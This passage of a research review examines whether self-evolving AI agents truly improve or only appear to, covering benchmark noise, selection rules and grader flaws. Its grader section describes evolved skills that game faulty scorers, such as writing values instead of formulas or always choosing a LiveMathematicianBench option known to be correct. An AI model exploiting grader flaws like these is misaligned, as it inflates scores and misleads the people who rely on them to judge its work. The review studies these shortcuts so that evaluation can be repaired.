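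Three designs that had not evolved also scored lower when the tests were repeated, so evolutionary selection can't explain their falls. Including the evolved design, the four falls ranged from 5% to 7%. Scores typically varied by only three or four problems between tests, so ordinary luck wouldn't produce falls of five to eight problems in all four cases. Somebody may have chosen to follow up the original single tests because their scores were unusually high, but McAndrews doesn't say so. Either way, a reader who saw only those tests would have overestimated every design.

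Zeng and colleagues provide much more evidence, from 1,030 runs of seven evolution methods, using six language models and four benchmarks. They tested the results in more than 2.1 million task attempts. Four of the methods evolve prompts, skills or memories, and three evolve harnesses. They tested what they call the Resolution Hypothesis, that language models already propose useful changes but the tests are too noisy to identify them. A test's resolution is the smallest true improvement it can reliably detect.

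To check whether agents had improved during evolution, one study retested every version from eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite and eight of GEPA, a method that evolves prompts, with each of two models. The retest used the same 18 Terminal-Bench tasks as the evolution runs, but with eight attempts at each task instead of one. The scores recorded during evolution had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points, while the changes on retesting ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Overfitting to the tasks can't explain the difference, because the tasks were the same, so the recorded gains were almost entirely luck.

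Lucky choices also made runs of the same method diverge in performance. The runs all began with the same text, but by the last round their true performances had a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model.

### Choosing between two candidates

These results could also mean that the language models had nothing useful to propose. To check, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The best skill succeeded in 57.5% of its attempts, compared with an average of 49.2%. But with only 160 attempts per skill, luck could account for most of that lead.

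They therefore simulated sets of 100 equally good skills and compared them with the real set. When they picked the best skill for each task, the real set scored 3.4 points higher than the simulated ones. Under other assumptions about how widely true success rates can vary, the difference ranged from 2.2 points, which was too small to distinguish from luck, to 6.4. Useful skills probably existed, but their advantage was modest.

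A separate experiment tested whether selection could find the better skills. For each of 11 tasks, the selector used one attempt with each of 100 skills, and the remaining attempts showed how good the skills were. The selector picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. With two attempts, the selection rules of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA were right 48.6% of the time.

Trying each skill once reveals little about which is better. Suppose one skill succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. If only one of them passes, the selector picks that one, and otherwise it picks at random. It will choose the better skill 55% of the time, which is 50% plus half the difference in success rates. With a difference of 3 points, it would choose the better skill 51.5% of the time.

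Real evolution runs use more than one task, so they should do somewhat better. On the 53 test tasks of Terminal-Bench, an agent's score varies by about 4 points between tests, so on 18 similar tasks it would vary by nearly 7. A candidate that is truly 3 points better would score higher a little over 60% of the time. That is still a weak basis for accepting a change, and the retested runs show the results of relying on it.

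A language model can also act as the judge by reading the transcript of an attempt. Zeng and colleagues tried this in three ways, without telling the judge whether the attempt had succeeded. Judges picked the better skill 45.4% of the time when they gave each transcript a score, 49.0% when they compared two transcripts directly, in both orders, and 46.9% when they first had to identify errors and their causes.

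All three used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger judge might do better. But even a judge that understood a transcript perfectly would see only one attempt, which may have gone unusually well or badly. The experiment also didn't test whether judges can spot exploits. The researchers used language models for the easier job of deciding whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer, and accepted it only if two models agreed.

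When SkillOpt-Lite averaged 16 attempts per validation task instead of using one, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate sometimes got a very high score by luck, and later candidates couldn't beat it, so progress stopped within four rounds. Averaging removed most of these lucky scores. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because it changes the noise but not the method of proposing changes, though it requires 16 times as many validation attempts.

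### Comparing evolution methods

Published comparisons have the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new methods beat their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variation, and only six were averages over more than one evolution run.

Detecting a true difference of that size takes the 5 to 23 runs per method mentioned earlier, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also simulated how often a comparison based on one run of each method would correctly identify the best of four:

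| Benchmark | Runs per method, testing each result once | Runs per method, testing each result many times | Best of four methods identified from single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

A single-run comparison on Terminal-Bench is little better than guessing, which would identify the best method 25% of the time. Retesting helps most on this benchmark because nearly all the variation comes from the tests rather than from differences between runs. The figure of one run for SpreadsheetBench is too optimistic in practice, since a researcher with one run can't estimate how much runs vary.

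### Reading the evolved text and repairing the grader

Some published gains are far too large to be luck. SkillOpt-Lite, for example, reported gains of 36 to 45 points on SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets. Zeng and colleagues investigated such gains on 12 benchmarks with three models. They had a language model flag instructions in the evolved texts that might explain the gain. They then checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a single rule, and added only that rule to the original agent. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where evolution had raised the score by more than 3 points, the rule alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

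Most of the rules worked because of a flaw in the evaluation. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader read cells without calculating their formulas, so every formula counted as an empty cell. The evolved advice was to write the computed values instead of formulas. When the researchers repaired this grader and the others with known flaws and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

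These are some of the scores for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Benchmark | Flaw in the evaluation | Before and after evolution | Original agent plus one rule | Before and after, with the flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas count as empty cells | 35.3, 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4, 75.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Only a bare whole number counts | 11.5, 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3, 82.8 |
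| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | The instruction to give a bare value is missing | 35.5, 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0, 60.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option is correct whenever it appears | 37.0, 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8, 59.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | Correct answers in different words count as wrong | 51.2, 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8, 89.2 |

Not all of this is cheating. An agent that learns to give its answer as a bare number is following a rule that nobody had told it about, but that doesn't show it has become better at mathematics. LiveMathematicianBench has a more serious flaw. In 85 of its 177 published questions, one multiple-choice option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This is the right answer in all 85, so an agent can answer nearly half the questions without doing any mathematics.

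The single rule worked less well on this benchmark. Luna chose the special option in 27% of the questions where it was correct when given only the rule, and in 92% when given the full evolved skill. Besides the shortcut itself, evolution had found an effective way to prompt the model to use it. The skill gave a reason for choosing the option, listed the different ways it might be worded, and repeated the instruction just before the final answer.

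The researchers wrote each rule after reading the evolved text, so the test shows that one sentence can produce the gain, but not that the rest of the text is useless. Some gains survived the repairs. On HotpotQA, GEPA kept 5.5 to 7.6 points because its prompts led the agent to find more of the relevant articles. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, two of the methods that evolve harnesses gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original harness showed the agent only the last two steps of its history, and one run gained 29 points by changing only that limit. Here, reading the code showed that a suspiciously large gain was genuine.

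Fixing one flaw in a grader can leave another. The corrected SpreadsheetBench grader calculated formulas properly but still compared only the resulting values, so an agent could pass by writing a number where the user had asked for a formula. With this grader, AHE, a method that evolves harnesses, gained 11 to 13 points on tasks that asked for a formula but only 3 to 4 on the others.

### What the agent does with the text

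An evolved instruction may have no effect, so researchers need to read transcripts as well as the skills themselves. Under the repaired SpreadsheetBench grader, writing values instead of formulas still had a small advantage, because the spreadsheet program couldn't calculate some functions. Zeng and colleagues evolved 12 skills with this grader. Six contained an instruction to write values, but only two led the agent to do so consistently.

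Transcripts also provide measurements, as trajectories do for robots, such as how often an agent runs a test or other check immediately after changing a file. AHE lowered this rate by 18 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, with no detectable change in the success rate. Another measure, the share of checking commands whose error messages the agent could see, had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than success or failure. Such measures can reveal changes in behaviour that the score is too noisy to show, but they are a poor substitute for it because an agent can check its work carefully and still fail.

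Removing an input is as useful a test here as it is with robots. SearchQA is supposed to test whether an agent can answer questions from search results. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the search results, one model's score fell from 84.2 to 81.9, and the other two models' scores rose slightly. The models evidently knew most of the answers already, so a high SearchQA score is poor evidence that an agent can use search results.

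### Shortcuts that also work on new tasks

Testing an agent on new tasks from the same benchmark doesn't reveal a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark. The formula rule, for example, helps on any spreadsheet task scored by the faulty grader. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the tasks but changing how the benchmark presents them, such as by moving files to different folders or returning the parts of a search result in a different order. The questions, documents and correct answers stay the same, so an agent that has really improved should keep most of its advantage.

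They measure the loss of gain. Suppose evolution raises an agent's score from 40 to 60 on the original benchmark. After the change in presentation, the original agent scores 38 and the evolved one 46. The gain has fallen from 20 points to 8, so 12 points depended on the original presentation. Comparing gains instead of scores allows for the fact that the new presentation may be harder for every agent.

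Their method, CHASE, includes this test in the evolutionary loop. One language model edits the harness, and another looks for a change in how the tasks are presented that removes as much of the gain as possible. Automatic checks confirm that the tasks themselves have not changed, and the program then repeats the comparison on new tasks. If this confirms the loss, later versions of the harness must keep their gains under that presentation too. This is close to Jakobi's idea of varying everything that a robot's behaviour should not depend on, but a program searches for the variations instead of a designer listing them.

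Zhu and colleagues compared their method, CHASE, with a competing method, HarnessEvolve, on a benchmark of programming tasks. When they changed the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of the fields in the tools' output, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. But the comparison used only 21 tasks, so HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.76 points is equivalent to a single task. CHASE also selects harnesses for their ability to survive such changes. The result is clearer on an artificial benchmark with known shortcuts, where CHASE scored 38.30% and HarnessEvolve 18.27% after the researchers removed the shortcuts.

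The order of the tasks can also matter, particularly for agents that build up memories. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested two methods of this kind. They expected a 1.5% improvement, but performance fell by 4.5% when they shuffled the tasks. They read the agents' memories by hand and suggest that vague descriptions of the tasks and their surroundings contributed to the problem. Shuffling requires only extra runs, and an agent that improves in just one order has probably not learned anything reliable.

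### Accepting a change only if it beats the noise

A system can require stronger evidence before it accepts a change, instead of correcting lucky scores afterwards. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) describe a team of language-model agents that run machine-learning experiments and share one champion program. If a program becomes champion through a lucky score, every later experiment starts from the wrong program. Gao and colleagues call this problem "champion pollution".

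Their rule depends on σ, the standard deviation of the score when the same program runs repeatedly, which the system estimates from pairs of runs. If a new program beats the champion by more than 2σ, the system accepts it immediately. If the lead is smaller, the system runs the program again with a new random seed and accepts it only if it beats the champion both times.

This rule is better than accepting every higher score, but it is still lenient. Suppose a new program is exactly as good as the champion and the champion's recorded score is accurate. The new program has a 2.3% chance of beating that score by more than 2σ. It has a 47.7% chance of beating it by less, and half of those programs pass the second test. The rule accepts about 26% of such programs, compared with 50% if one higher score were enough.

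In one experiment, the agents reduced a language model's prediction error from 0.9777 to 0.9730 through seven accepted changes. The average improvement per change was about 0.0007, roughly equal to σ. The total improvement is nearly seven times σ and probably mostly real, but some of the changes may have contributed nothing. Gao and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what each contributed, but the four parts in their main comparison did not include the acceptance rule.

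In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) proposes a stricter rule that uses the same betting method as N-SCORE, the sequential test for robots. The old and new versions of an agent attempt the same problems, and the program ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. Each win for the new version multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each loss halves it. Reaching the threshold of 20 takes eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one loss.

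The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each change separately, so a run that tests 100 useless changes could still accept five of them on average.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models solving school mathematics problems. Each prompt began with a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large, known improvement. A program that accepted every higher score made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on 120 new problems. PACE made only the one useful change in every run and needed about 18% fewer test problems. When no real improvement was available, PACE made almost no changes, but the simpler program still made 13 to 21 per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

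PACE has difficulty with small improvements. With a milder harmful instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 and the simpler program gained 18. The experiments used only 40 problems for selection. If each problem counts once, a new prompt that changes the result on seven of them cannot reach the threshold, even if all seven improve. Most useful changes to a modern agent may be worth only a few points, so with a test this small PACE would prevent false progress mainly by rejecting nearly everything. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well in the main experiment, which suggests that the paired comparison and the higher standard of evidence matter more than the betting.

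### Where evolution may work better

Zeng and colleagues studied only methods that leave the language model unchanged, and their evidence about choosing between candidates comes entirely from Terminal-Bench. Training the model itself could produce larger changes that are easier to detect, and other benchmarks may be less noisy.

Evolution also seems to help when a task gives frequent and detailed feedback. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares evolved harnesses with simpler ways of searching for a solution, such as making more attempts at each task. Both methods get the same amount of feedback and computing, because an evolved agent could otherwise appear better just because it had more attempts. Evolution beat simple search by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, and by 11% on another set of games. The harnesses were evolved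 for the particular game, so these gains are not evidence that the same harness would help elsewhere.

The results may also differ when evolution produces a program that solves the task directly. Such a program can often be scored exactly, for example by checking whether its output is correct, and then it gets the same score every time. Zeng and colleagues cite steady progress in evolving programs for graphics processors, visual puzzles and Atari games, and leave open whether their hypothesis applies to such programs.

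Exact scores remove luck, but evolved agents can still exploit the objective. According to ZayxShawn, the developers of several systems that evolve agents and their code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, acknowledge that this problem is unsolved.
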